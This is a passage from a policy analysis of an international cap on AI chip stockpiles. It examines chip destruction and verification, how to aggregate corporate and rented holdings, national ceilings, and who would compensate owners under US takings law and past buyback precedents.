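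Permanently disabling a chip could be as simple as drilling through the processor. Chips could also be partially disabled. Manufacturers already turn off sections of some chips by blowing microscopic fuses, and treaty members could use this method to cut the fast links that large training runs need. The chip could still run small models, much as a converted tank could still push earth. A software restriction would be much weaker. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on cryptocurrency mining speed, and within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Partial disabling would need a quota like the one for converted tanks until engineers had tried hard to reverse it and failed.

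Shredding chips makes them impossible to repair, but it also destroys the evidence of what was shredded, so inspectors would have to do most of their work beforehand.

### Data, waste and counterfeits

A GPU's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the server's drives keep theirs, which may include model weights or customers' records. Nvidia's H100 server has ten drives for its eight GPUs, so five million chips would come with about six million drives. Owners could remove and wipe the drives under their own rules. Inspectors would only need to check that the crates leaving the site contained drives and not processors.

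Scrapping five million H100s with their servers would create only about 80,000 tonnes of waste, roughly 0.1% of the 62 million tonnes of electronic waste that the world produced in 2022. But shredding circuit boards makes toxic dust, so the sites would need filters. Shipping scrap to a neutral country could cause delays, because since 2025 the Basel Convention on hazardous waste has required the importing country's consent for all electronic waste.

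An owner could also swap labels, let inspectors watch the destruction of a dead or cheaper processor, and keep the real H100.

The best protection against fakes is to test chips just before they are destroyed. H100s and later Nvidia data-centre chips contain a secret key, installed at the factory, that can sign messages. An inspector could send a chip a random message to sign, then check the signature against the manufacturer's records. If an owner had put 10,000 fakes among five million chips, testing about 1,500 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

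A dead chip can't produce a cryptographic signature, so an owner might falsely claim that many of its missing chips had died. The CFE Treaty addressed a similar problem by capping the accidental losses a state could count at 1.5% of its ceiling in each category and requiring documentary evidence for them. It also gave states credit only for eliminating weapons they had declared at signature. Without a similar rule for chips, an owner could buy scrap processors and shred those instead of its own.

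### Five million chips on the CFE timetable

Suppose a holder has six million H100s and must reduce that to one million. The last column shows how much its remaining chips could do compared with the original six million if algorithms improved threefold a year.

| Deadline | Destroyed in total | Destroyed per day since the last deadline | Chips left | Effective capacity (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
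| 16 months | 1.25 million | 2,600 | 4.75 million | 3.4 |
| 28 months | 3 million | 4,800 | 3 million | 6.5 |
| 40 months | 5 million | 5,500 | 1 million | 6.5 |

The CFE parties together removed about 39 items a day, but a chip is far smaller than a tank. With 20 sites, each site would have to destroy only about 270 chips, or 34 servers, a day even in the busiest phase. If an inspector spent five minutes on each chip, about 60 inspectors could check all five million within the 40 months, and about 400 could do it in six months.

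A faster schedule would therefore be practical, and it would be necessary if the limit is meant to slow AI. On the CFE timetable, the holder would give up five sixths of its chips but could still do over six times as much with the rest as it could at the start. Phases do help keep rivals in balance, since each side can stop if the other misses a deadline. But if American companies owned nearly all the excess, China would have little to destroy in return.

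Owners would scrap their worst chips first, much as Hungary included 18 T-34s, a Second World War design, among the tanks it presented in 1993. A holder that could satisfy a chip treaty by shredding any five million chips would choose A100s and lose only about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The chip treaty would therefore have to measure reductions in H100-equivalents, the same unit as the limit. Removing five million H100-equivalents would then take about 16 million A100s or 2.2 million B200s.

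The CFE Treaty's rule for weapons awaiting disposal would be too lax for chips. Outside its main reduction programme, the treaty exempted such weapons from its limits, up to 1% of a state's holdings or 250 items, whichever was greater. Under a 1% rule, a holder of six million H100s could exempt 60,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks at 40% utilisation.

### Destroying the excess or storing it

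The main argument for destroying excess chips is that it lengthens breakout time, by an amount that depends on the size of the training run. At 40% utilisation, the holder's one million legal H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in three days, so destroying the other five million would add almost no warning. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take 293 days on one million chips but 49 days on six million, plus the time to reinstall the other five million, so destruction could add up to eight months of warning. Destroyed chips also stay destroyed if the treaty ends, as the CFE tanks did, and nobody has to guard the remains for decades.

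Storing excess chips would cost less than destroying them, because owners would keep property they might later use or sell, and governments would owe less compensation. Owners could also get their chips back if the fears behind the limit proved exaggerated or researchers learned to make powerful AI safe. Governments unsure about a treaty would probably find it much easier to agree to sealed storage than to destruction.

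*If Anyone Builds It* points out that keeping chips in monitored facilities would make them easier to destroy later if a country kept violating the treaty. It also suggests that engineers could fit existing chips with secure monitoring in one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Stored chips could then return to permitted work.

But a chip in a dry warehouse might work for many years, whereas the Russian general who asked for more time in 1995 said that weather and neglect had made the tanks beyond the Urals useless. If other holders could buy new chips, the stored ones would gradually become outdated. If chip speed kept growing 1.35-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, new chips would be about 4.5 times as fast after five years. If nobody could buy new chips, the stored ones would remain as good as any in use, and better algorithms would make them more dangerous.

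Storing chips abroad would make them harder to seize. Iran did something similar in December 2015, when it shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. But it would be difficult to find a country that both Washington and Beijing trusted with millions of processors, and the host would acquire an enormous reserve of its own.

The two methods can also work in sequence. Owners could switch off and seal all the excess chips within weeks, which would remove them from use long before the first CFE-style deadline, and then shred them in stages under inspection. But they might never get to the shredding. Russia took twelve years to destroy the tanks it had promised to destroy in less than five, and it had far less use for them than a technology company would have for its chips.

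## Corporate groups, rented chips and the splitting of holdings

A company over its limit could avoid shredding or storing its excess chips by transferring ownership of them to another company. Registering a new company in Delaware costs little more than $100. If the limit is one million H100-equivalents and applies to each registered company separately, a group with ten subsidiaries may hold ten million. A limit on companies therefore needs an aggregation rule, which counts the holdings of related companies as one holder's.

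Wholly owned subsidiaries are the easy case. A group can also put chips in a joint venture with another firm, or in a financing vehicle, which is a company that investors set up to buy equipment and lease it out. It can also rent chips without owning any.

### One group under three rules

Suppose a group uses 1.8 million H100-equivalents and alone decides what runs on them. Some of the chips belong to two companies that the group owns only in part, with outside investors owning the rest. A majority rule counts all of a company's chips if the group owns at least half of the company, and none otherwise. A proportional rule counts a share of each company's chips equal to the group's stake in the company. A control rule counts every chip whose use the group can direct.

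| Where the chips are | Number | Majority rule | Proportional rule | Control rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Company the group owns 51% of | 300,000 | 300,000 | 153,000 | 300,000 |
| Financing vehicle it owns 49% of | 400,000 | 0 | 196,000 | 400,000 |
| Five-year lease from a cloud company | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Total | 1,800,000 | 900,000 | 949,000 | 1,800,000 |

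With a limit of one million chips, the group complies under the majority rule but exceeds the limit by 80% under the control rule. If it sold enough shares to reduce its 51% stake to 49%, the majority rule would stop counting another 300,000 chips, although the same people would still be using them. The proportional rule would count only 6,000 fewer.

The majority rule also misses joint ventures that have no majority owner. If four companies each own a quarter of a venture, its chips count toward none of their limits. The venture would presumably have its own limit, so four companies at their limits could create a fifth holder with another million chips, and could repeat this with more ventures.

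### How existing laws add companies together

American regulators have dealt with this problem in several fields.

| Law | What links two companies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 50% ownership | In force |
| Export controls (affiliates rule) | 50% ownership | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Commodity position limits | 10% ownership, control of trading, or an agreement to act together | In force, with most filings waived |
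| Radio spectrum cap | Usually 20% ownership, or a contract to run the business | Abolished in 2003 |

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people and companies on its sanctions list. Its 50% rule extends the freeze to any company in which listed owners together hold at least a 50% stake, directly or through other companies. The law firm Davis Polk explains that control without ownership was not enough to trigger the freeze, because OFAC preferred a clear rule to one with the widest reach.

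Sanctioned owners respond by giving up their shares on paper. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how the Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest and kept the foundations' money out of American banks. In 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, $216 million, mainly for managing a sanctioned oligarch's investment through his nephew.

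The guidance lists warning signs, such as a price below market value, a buyer with close ties to the seller, and a transfer just before or after the sanctions. Davis Polk objects that OFAC has replaced a clear test with a judgement about all the circumstances, and that it penalised some firms that had taken legal advice based on the published rule.

A chip regulator would face the same conflict between clarity and reach. It would learn little from the timing of a sale, since every owner with too many chips would have to sell before the deadline. It would learn much more from whether the seller kept using the chips, because a company that sells 300,000 chips and rents them back the next day still has the same computing power.

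BIS also faced evasion through subsidiaries. Its Entity List restricts exports to named foreign companies, but the restrictions used to exclude legally distinct subsidiaries, and listed companies could set up new firms faster than BIS could name them. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) therefore adopted OFAC's 50% ownership threshold. In its main example, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, so the restrictions apply to the third. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the restrictions apply to the fourth as well, even though the two listed companies' combined financial stake in it is only 25%.

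If an exporter can't work out what share of a buyer belongs to listed companies, it must find out or get a licence. This rule would suit chips well, because a buyer couldn't benefit from hiding its owners. But adding owners' stakes together creates a difficulty for a limit on chip stocks. BIS only had to decide whether the jointly owned company was restricted, whereas a treaty would have to specify whose limit that company's chips count against.

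The affiliates rule has almost no record of compliance because BIS suspended it six weeks after it took effect on 29 September 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between Washington and Beijing. Any aggregation rule that mainly burdens one country's companies could likewise become a concession in trade talks.

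Position limits are a closer parallel because they cap a quantity. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many futures contracts, which are agreements to buy or sell a commodity later at a fixed price, one speculator may hold. CME Group's *Position Limits* explains that traders must add together all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10%. The CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) also covers people who trade together under an express or implied agreement. The CFTC kept the 10% threshold because it had generally found that owners of smaller stakes did not control trading. In the example above, the financing vehicle would count under a 10% threshold, bringing the group's total to 1.3 million.

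An owner of more than 10% of a company can still count the company's positions separately if a firewall divides the two. CFTC's *No-Action Relief Regarding Position Aggregation Requirements Under Regulation 150.4* (2017) quotes one condition, that neither knows the other's trading decisions. The CFTC first proposed making majority owners apply for this exemption, but it later let them file a notice instead. Its staff then waived most of the notices. According to Ropes & Gray (2025), traders need to file one only if the CFTC or an exchange asks, and the latest waiver lasts until the CFTC writes a new rule. CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that traders do not submit these notices and calls its estimates of the paperwork "hypothetical". The limits still apply, but the CFTC has no routine list of who uses the exemption.

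Firewalls would work badly for chips. The CFTC is concerned with who makes trading decisions now, and a firewall can keep those decisions separate. But a limit meant to lengthen breakout time has to be based on what a group could do after it decides to cheat, and a parent company could remove an internal firewall within hours.

An ownership threshold as low as 10% would need an exception for passive investors. The fund manager Vanguard has held between 7% and 10% of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, so with a slightly lower threshold, these three rivals could count as one holder. The CFTC has such an exception. National Law Review (2024) reports that a passive investor in a fund does not have to add up the positions of companies the fund owns, unless the investor puts money into parallel funds to get around the limits.

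In 1994, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) capped the radio spectrum that a mobile phone company could hold in any area at 45 megahertz, a quarter of the main mobile bands. A licence generally counted in full toward the cap of anyone who owned at least 20% of the licensee, and of anyone who ran its business under a management contract. The FCC raised the cap to 55 megahertz in 2001 and dropped it in 2003, preferring to review each merger separately. Under rules it adopted in 2014, spectrum on a long-term lease counts toward the holdings of both the owner and the user.

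A dispute over spectrum discounts shows how far contracts can separate ownership from control. In an auction that ended in 2015, two companies claimed $3.3 billion in discounts meant for small businesses. The satellite company Dish owned 85% of each but said it did not control them. The FCC read their contracts, concluded that it did, and refused the discounts. A federal appeals court upheld the final decision in 2022, seven years after the auction, which is long enough for chips to become well out of date.

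### Who owns the chips that developers use

The best-known AI developers use chips that mostly belong to other companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Large chip owners also rent from other companies. Meta has signed deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again.

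According to CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus, Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and CoreWeave borrows through subsidiaries that pledge their GPUs as collateral. A single chip could therefore belong to a CoreWeave subsidiary, secure a loan, be rented to Microsoft, and run a model for OpenAI.

xAI uses a financing vehicle. In January 2026, the investment firm Apollo announced funding for Valor Compute Infrastructure, which was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200s, to lease to an xAI subsidiary. Meta's arrangement for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is different. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture and Meta owns 20%, but Meta's announcement in October 2025 described the venture's assets as buildings, power, cooling and network connections. The owner of a data centre may own none of the chips inside it.

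Anthropic announced the same month that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs. If all one million were TPU7x chips, they would equal 2.3 million H100s in computing power, more than twice what a one-million limit allows. But any TPUs Anthropic rented would legally belong to somebody else.

### Owner, user or beneficiary

A treaty could define a chip's holder as its legal owner, the party able to direct its use, or the party that benefits from its output.

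| Test | Who holds a chip that a developer rents | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal owner | The cloud company | Rent chips instead of buying them |
| Power to direct use | The developer, and perhaps the cloud company | Rent through several nominal customers |
| Beneficiary of the output | The developer, and perhaps its customers | Share results informally with a partner |

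A cap based on legal ownership is the easiest to check, because inspectors can compare sales records with serial numbers. But it would hardly limit OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer could rent a million H100-equivalents from each of three cloud companies and use three million, while every owner stayed under the cap.

The power to direct how chips are used fits the aims of a limit better, but two parties may have it. The customer chooses which jobs to run. The cloud company controls the building and could take the chips back in a crisis, regardless of the contract. Which party matters more depends on whether the treaty is meant to prevent concentration in ordinary times or a sudden breakout.

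A treaty could borrow wording from accounting standards, under which a contract contains a lease if the customer can direct the use of an identified asset and obtain nearly all the economic benefit from it. There is usually no lease if the supplier has a real right to substitute other equipment and would gain from doing so. Cloud companies could easily write contracts to fit this exception, so a treaty should count the computing power a customer can use, not particular machines. It should also count short rentals, because 100,000 H100s can finish a very large training run in about a month.

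The benefit test could cover a company that pays a partner to do its research. But it is too broad to be the main rule, since everyone who uses a chatbot benefits from the chips that run it.

Epoch AI's informal definition of ownership mixes these tests. Epoch AI counts rented chips as the cloud company's, but it counts chips in jointly owned data centres as xAI's, even though outside investors may own part of them. It also warns readers not to use its figures to work out what assets a company owns.

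In a treaty, this mixture would be easy to exploit. A five-year lease from a financing vehicle and a five-year exclusive contract with a cloud company give the user much the same access to chips. If one counted toward the user's limit and the other toward the supplier's, developers would ask their financiers to present themselves as cloud companies. Counting long rentals toward both parties' limits, as the FCC does with spectrum, would remove that incentive. But a cloud company would then use up its limit on chips it had promised to others.

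### Chips abroad

National limits raise a similar question when a company keeps chips in another country. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had licences to ship chips equivalent to 81,900 A100s, or about 26,000 H100s, to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In a larger project, the Abu Dhabi company G42 is building a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

Suppose each country may have up to two million H100-equivalents, and American companies own 1.8 million at home and 400,000 in the UAE, where local companies own another 100,000.

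| Chips count for | United States | UAE | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's state | 2.2 million | 0.1 million | 2.3 million |
| The host state | 1.8 million | 0.5 million | 2.3 million |
| Both | 2.2 million | 0.5 million | 2.7 million |

If chips counted only for the host country, American companies could avoid their country's limit by building abroad. If they counted only for the owner's country, the UAE could host a very large stock, which it might seize, while declaring only 100,000 chips. Counting them for both countries closes both gaps but counts 400,000 chips twice. Inspectors would have to subtract the duplicates before comparing the declarations with world production.

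The updated CFE Treaty that NATO members refused to ratify would have given each state a national ceiling for its own weapons anywhere in the treaty area, and a territorial ceiling for all weapons on its soil, including those of foreign armies. A chip treaty could likewise set the two ceilings separately, so that a small country could host foreign data centres without gaining the right to own as many chips itself. Many governments would need such a rule. Epoch AI reports that about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 came from projects it calls "sovereign AI", but that companies rather than states appear to own most of these projects.

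American export rules increasingly depend on who owns a company rather than where it is located. Under the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, a Chinese firm's Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep the computing power for these customers separate from the rest. That may be sensible legal advice, but under a stock limit, similar separation could be a way to split a holding.

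A chip in Malaysia that a Japanese company owns and a Chinese company uses could count toward three countries' limits. A treaty's register could list all three countries even if the chip counts toward the limits of only two.

### Proposals for companies in 2026

The AI Futures Project published two sets of proposals for AI companies in 2026, and neither would cap the number of chips a company holds. In August, Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the US government:

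- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results companies must publish.
- A rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
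- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would judge.

The minimum shares in the second option would leave 5% for everything else. That is 50,000 H100-equivalents for a company with one million, but 250,000 for a company with five million.

In November, Larsen and Dean proposed the 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research. The disclosures they propose would cover all the computing power a company uses, including rented chips that an ownership test would miss. Companies might publish them every two weeks, at first under California's AI safety law and later in financial reports, where false statements carry real liability.

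Larsen and Dean list "external compute" among the loopholes that worry them most, because a company could exploit it without lying outright. They would require each company to state explicitly that it is not exploiting this loophole. They also think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all the computing power a company uses, a company with one million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000.

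A company gains under a stock limit by making its group look small, but under a 15% cap on shares it gains by making the group look large, for example by merging with a cloud company that uses most of its chips to serve customers. If governments adopted both limits, they would have to define the group the same way for each, or companies would count a subsidiary for one and leave it out of the other.

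## Who would pay for chips taken out of use

Once a treaty settles which company holds each chip, some companies will own more than they are allowed to keep, and somebody will lose money on chips that still work. The technical proposals give little detail on who would bear that loss. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their review. Scher and colleagues treat compensation mainly as a way to find small clusters. They rate it very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents within a country, but don't list it among the useful tools for clusters of 10,000 or more, which contain most of the chips and would account for most of the cost.

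### The size of the bill

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, so five million would have cost about $156 billion new. Governments would have little reason to pay that much for used chips. The table shows the value of those five million chips two years after purchase.

| Basis of valuation | Total |
|---|---|
| Original price | $156 billion |
| Original price, less two years of five-year depreciation | $94 billion |
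| Price of new chips with the same total speed | $81 billion |
| Price of such new chips, less two years of five-year depreciation | $48 billion |

The third row uses Epoch AI's 2023 estimate that, for chips designed for machine learning, computing speed per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. The last row is probably closest to what a buyer would pay in an ordinary market. In a shortage, used chips could sell for much more.

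These figures leave out the rest of the data centre. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. Five million H100s need about five gigawatts, so the buildings, cooling and other equipment might have cost another $75 billion to $125 billion. A company with a long-term contract for five gigawatts of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would also owe $2.6 billion a year. It could resell the power and perhaps reuse the buildings, so its loss would be smaller.

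Compensation might not cover what a company still owes on its chips. Suppose a company borrowed $25,000 to buy an H100 and repaid 40% of the loan in two years, so it still owes $15,000. Compensation based on the original price less depreciation would be $18,750, enough to repay the lender. Compensation based on the last row of the table would be about $9,700, which would leave the company $5,300 short on every chip it gave up.

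Owners would also lose income. CoreWeave's revenue was $5.1 billion in 2025, and it ended the year with 852,000 H100-equivalents, which works out to about $6,000 each. The true rate was higher because it had fewer chips for most of the year. At $6,000 each, five million H100-equivalents would bring in $30 billion a year before running costs. But a chip's market price already reflects the income buyers expect from it, so a government that paid owners both the market price and the lost income would pay for that income twice.

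### Taking chips and regulating them

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could bring the country's chips into monitored facilities by taking them and paying their owners. Under a stock limit, the government's duty to pay would depend largely on whether courts thought the limit took chips or only regulated them.

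The leading case on taking movable property is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To keep the raisin market stable, a federal committee demanded 47% of growers' crops in one season and 30% in the next, free of charge. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $680,000. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay for goods it physically takes, just as it must pay for land. The Court said the Constitution treats a limit on production differently from a seizure, even though the limit might have cost growers as much.

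In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court found no taking, even though the government had banned the most profitable use of the property. Dealers could keep their Native American artefacts with eagle feathers but could not sell them, although the artefacts were older than the laws protecting the birds.

A limit on chip stockpiles might go further and order owners to destroy their chips. A 2018 federal rule did this with bump stocks, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. Owners had 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. They sued for compensation and lost. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that federal machine-gun law already limited their rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021). In 2024, the Supreme Court struck down the rule because bump stocks are not machine guns, and the owners revived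 their case.

The government then argued that it had not seized anything, since the owners had destroyed the devices themselves. The Court of Federal Claims rejected this in a ruling quoted by the property-law blog inversecondemnation (2025), holding that a legal order backed by penalties was enough to count as a seizure. In June 2026, a preliminary ruling in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2026) let the manufacturer Slide Fire pursue a claim for 85,000 bump stocks, which the company values at $350 to $1,200 each. The court has not awarded any money. Slide Fire may also seek the cost of destroying the bump stocks, but only because the rule was unlawful, so chip owners could not count on recovering that cost under a valid law.

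Chip owners would start from a stronger position than the bump-stock owners of 2021, because no earlier law made their chips suspect. The government's best defence would be that it may remove dangers without paying. In 1928, the Supreme Court let Virginia order red cedars cut down without paying for them, because they carried a disease of apple trees. inversecondemnation contrasts that case with a 1960 ruling that a few owners should not bear a burden that belongs to the whole public. inversecondemnation (2026) notes that a federal district court more recently found that a state ban on bump stocks was not a taking. But a chip is less obviously dangerous than a diseased tree, since the same model is legal for an owner below the limit.

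| What the government orders | Nearest precedent | Owner's claim to payment |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy or hand over chips | *Horne*; the 2025 and 2026 bump-stock rulings | Strong |
| Keep chips sealed and switched off | Cases on rules that reduce property's value | Uncertain |
| Keep using chips but do not sell them | *Andrus* | Weak |
| Buy no more chips | The remarks on production limits in *Horne* | Weak |

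In the second row, a court would usually weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action. A regulation that permanently removes all of a property's value can count as a taking without this weighing, but Smith cites a Supreme Court opinion under which a 95% loss is not enough. Sealed chips keep some value if their owner may run them again after the treaty ends, so this exception would probably not cover them.

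Letting owners keep the chips they already have would avoid most of these claims. Smith writes that Congress let owners keep existing machine guns in 1986 partly to avoid paying them large sums in compensation.

A president could not settle any of this alone. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. If the Senate approved a treaty but Congress did not fund the compensation, owners could still sue, and the dispute might last for years.

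### Foreign investors and Chinese owners

Foreign investors may have a second route to compensation. Under thousands of investment treaties, the host government must compensate them if it expropriates their property, and many of these treaties let them bring a claim before an international tribunal instead of a local court. Under most newer treaties, fair, non-discriminatory rules to protect the public do not count as expropriation, except in rare circumstances. That provision would help a government that restricted the use of chips more than one that took them away.

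The Swedish utility Vattenfall brought such a claim after Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants early, seeking more than €4 billion from Germany before a tribunal. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four utilities €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion for Vattenfall. Vattenfall dropped the case before the tribunal ruled, so the settlement does not show that it would have won. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette-packaging rules and lost in a 2016 ruling.

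The United States and China have no investment treaty in force with each other. An American company with data centres in a third country might have treaty protection, depending on that country's treaties and on which subsidiary owns the chips. The parties to a chip treaty could agree that reductions under it are not expropriation, but this would not bind countries that stayed out.

China's constitution allows the state to expropriate private property in the public interest and requires it to pay compensation, and the civil code extends this to movable goods. But courts cannot strike down national laws, so an owner has much less power to resist a low offer than in the United States. In 2021 the government shut down the country's Bitcoin mines without a general compensation scheme, and many miners shipped their machines abroad, which a chip treaty would have to prevent. Compensation could therefore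 be a bigger obstacle for the United States than for China, although local governments and state banks that financed Chinese data centres would also want their money back.

### What earlier programmes paid for

Governments have paid to remove weapons, guns, power plants and chemicals. The sums are modest beside the cost of five million chips.

| Programme | Who paid | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
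| Nunn-Lugar, from 1991 | US government | Roughly $400 million a year | Over 7,600 warheads deactivated and 900 long-range missiles destroyed by 2013 |
| Russian uranium purchase, 1993–2013 | Mostly American power companies | About $17 billion | 500 tonnes of weapons uranium turned into reactor fuel |
| Australian gun buyback, 1996–97 | Taxpayers, through a special levy | About A$304 million | About 640,000 guns destroyed |
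| First German coal auction, 2020 | German government | €317 million | 4.8 gigawatts of plants closed |
| Multilateral Fund, from 1991 | Richer countries | Over $4 billion | Helped poorer countries stop making CFCs by 2010 |

The Nunn-Lugar programme paid for dismantling Soviet weapons, not for the weapons themselves. Much of the money went to American contractors, which gave the US government some control over the spending but not over Russian decisions. The United States spent almost $100 million on a plant to dispose of missile fuel, then learned in 2002 that Russia had used the fuel for commercial space launches. A similar programme for chips would be cheap, since shredding chips costs far less than they are worth, but it would only attract owners who already had to give them up.

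The uranium purchase mostly paid for itself. Russia diluted the uranium and sold it to an American company, which sold it to power companies as fuel. For a time, that fuel supplied about a tenth of America's electricity. But when the market weakened, the deal needed public money, and Congress provided $325 million in 1998 to rescue it. Chips could similarly be downgraded by permanently cutting their fast links. Owners could then sell them for lighter work and would need less compensation. This would not help if the limit still counted the altered chips in full.

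After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns and bought them from their owners at listed prices. Its constitution requires "just terms" when the national government acquires property. The scheme removed perhaps a fifth of the country's guns, though researchers still disagree about how many deaths the new laws prevented. Australians have since imported enough legal guns to bring the total back to about its earlier level. A limit on chip stocks would prevent a similar rebound.

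Germany held auctions in which owners of hard-coal plants bid the payment they would accept to close them. In the first auction, the average successful bid was about €66,000 per megawatt, below the maximum of €165,000. One winner was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only five years earlier. The government ranked bids by cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, not just by cost per megawatt. But most lignite plants belonged to two companies, RWE and LEAG. The government negotiated with them directly and promised up to €4.35 billion.

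The Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, pays poorer countries the extra cost of replacing banned chemicals, usually in stages as they meet their targets. China, for example, received $150 million to close its CFC factories. Atmospheric measurements later showed new CFC emissions from eastern China after 2012, so somebody had started production again. A government that buys up chips would likewise have to keep watching for new chips.

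### Five ways to compensate owners

| Method | What the owner receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | A listed sum for each model | The government may set it too high or too low |
| Reverse auction | The price the owner bid | A few large owners can hold out |
| Tax credit | Lower taxes in later years | Loss-making companies gain little |
| Swap | Use of monitored computing | Somebody must run and pay for the shared site |
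| No payment | Nothing | Owners may sue or hide chips |

A fixed price is simplest for small owners. Scher and colleagues would also have governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them in secret. The price list would need frequent updates because chips lose value much faster than rifles.

In a reverse auction, owners name the price at which they would give up chips, and the government accepts the lowest bids. It would have to compare bids by price per H100-equivalent. Suppose one owner asks $3,000 for an A100, another $12,000 for an H100, and a third $25,000 for a B200. These bids come to about $9,400, $12,000 and $10,900 per H100-equivalent, so the government should buy the B200 before the H100, even though the B200 costs more per chip.

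An auction also needs competition. Auctions would suit a national ceiling, because any American company could offer to give up chips. If each company had its own ceiling, only Google could reduce Google's excess, so it would have no reason to bid low. Even under a national ceiling, five companies own most of the American stock, so the US government might end up negotiating with them instead, as the German government did over closing lignite plants.

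A tax credit spreads the cost over several years and may be easier to pass than a cash payment. But some owners of AI chips are unprofitable, so they would need a credit they could sell or claim as cash. Large American companies may also have already received tax relief, because a 2025 law lets them deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. At the 21% corporate rate, this saves about $6,600 on a $31,250 chip.

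In a swap, an owner gives up chips and gets computing time at a shared, monitored site. Ukraine accepted a similar deal in 1994, when it agreed to give up about 1,900 Soviet warheads partly in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations. According to the commentary on *Article V Chip Consolidation*, using the chips remotely is not too onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. A swap would reduce the stock only if the shared site had fewer chips than the owners gave up. A laboratory that used its 1,000 H100s a third of the time might accept guaranteed use of 400, but a cloud company that rented out nearly all of its chips would not.

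### Compensation and early buying

If governments promise to pay for surplus chips, companies have less to lose by hoarding them before a limit. The condition for profitable hoarding then becomes

r × V + (1 − r) × K > P

K is the compensation for each surrendered chip. As before, r is the share of the extra chips that the holder may keep, V is a chip's value under the limit, and P is today's price. For an owner who may keep half the extra chips, a refund of half the $31,250 price lowers the break-even value of V from $62,500 to about $46,900. If the government refunds the full price, any rise in value makes the extra chips profitable, just as under full grandfathering.

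Something similar happened with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories earned valuable carbon credits for destroying the gas, and some appear to have made extra refrigerant so they would have more gas to destroy. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

Earlier programmes used past dates to prevent this. Australia based its price list on market values in March 1996, the month before the shooting. The Multilateral Fund refused to pay for converting factories that companies had built after 25 July 1995. A South Carolina law of 1779, mentioned in the *Horne* opinion, paid for seized goods at the prices of the previous 9 October.

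A past date would work better for deciding how many chips a government pays for than for setting the price. If the government paid prices from two years ago, it would overpay owners whose chips had lost value as newer ones came out. It could instead pay only for chips that a company owned on the past date, at their current value minus any increase caused by the treaty. American courts generally exclude increases in value caused by a public project from compensation, so this pricing rule has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge.

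Refusing to pay for chips bought after the cut-off date is legally riskier, because they are still private property and *Horne* requires payment if the government takes them. Congress could try to sell licences for new chips on condition that buyers give up any surplus for free. The government lost a similar argument in *Horne* because selling raisins is an ordinary use of property, not a special benefit. The Court distinguished raisins from hazardous chemicals, for which the government may attach such conditions to a permit. The legality of a licence condition for chips might therefore depend on whether judges considered chips ordinary goods or hazardous ones.

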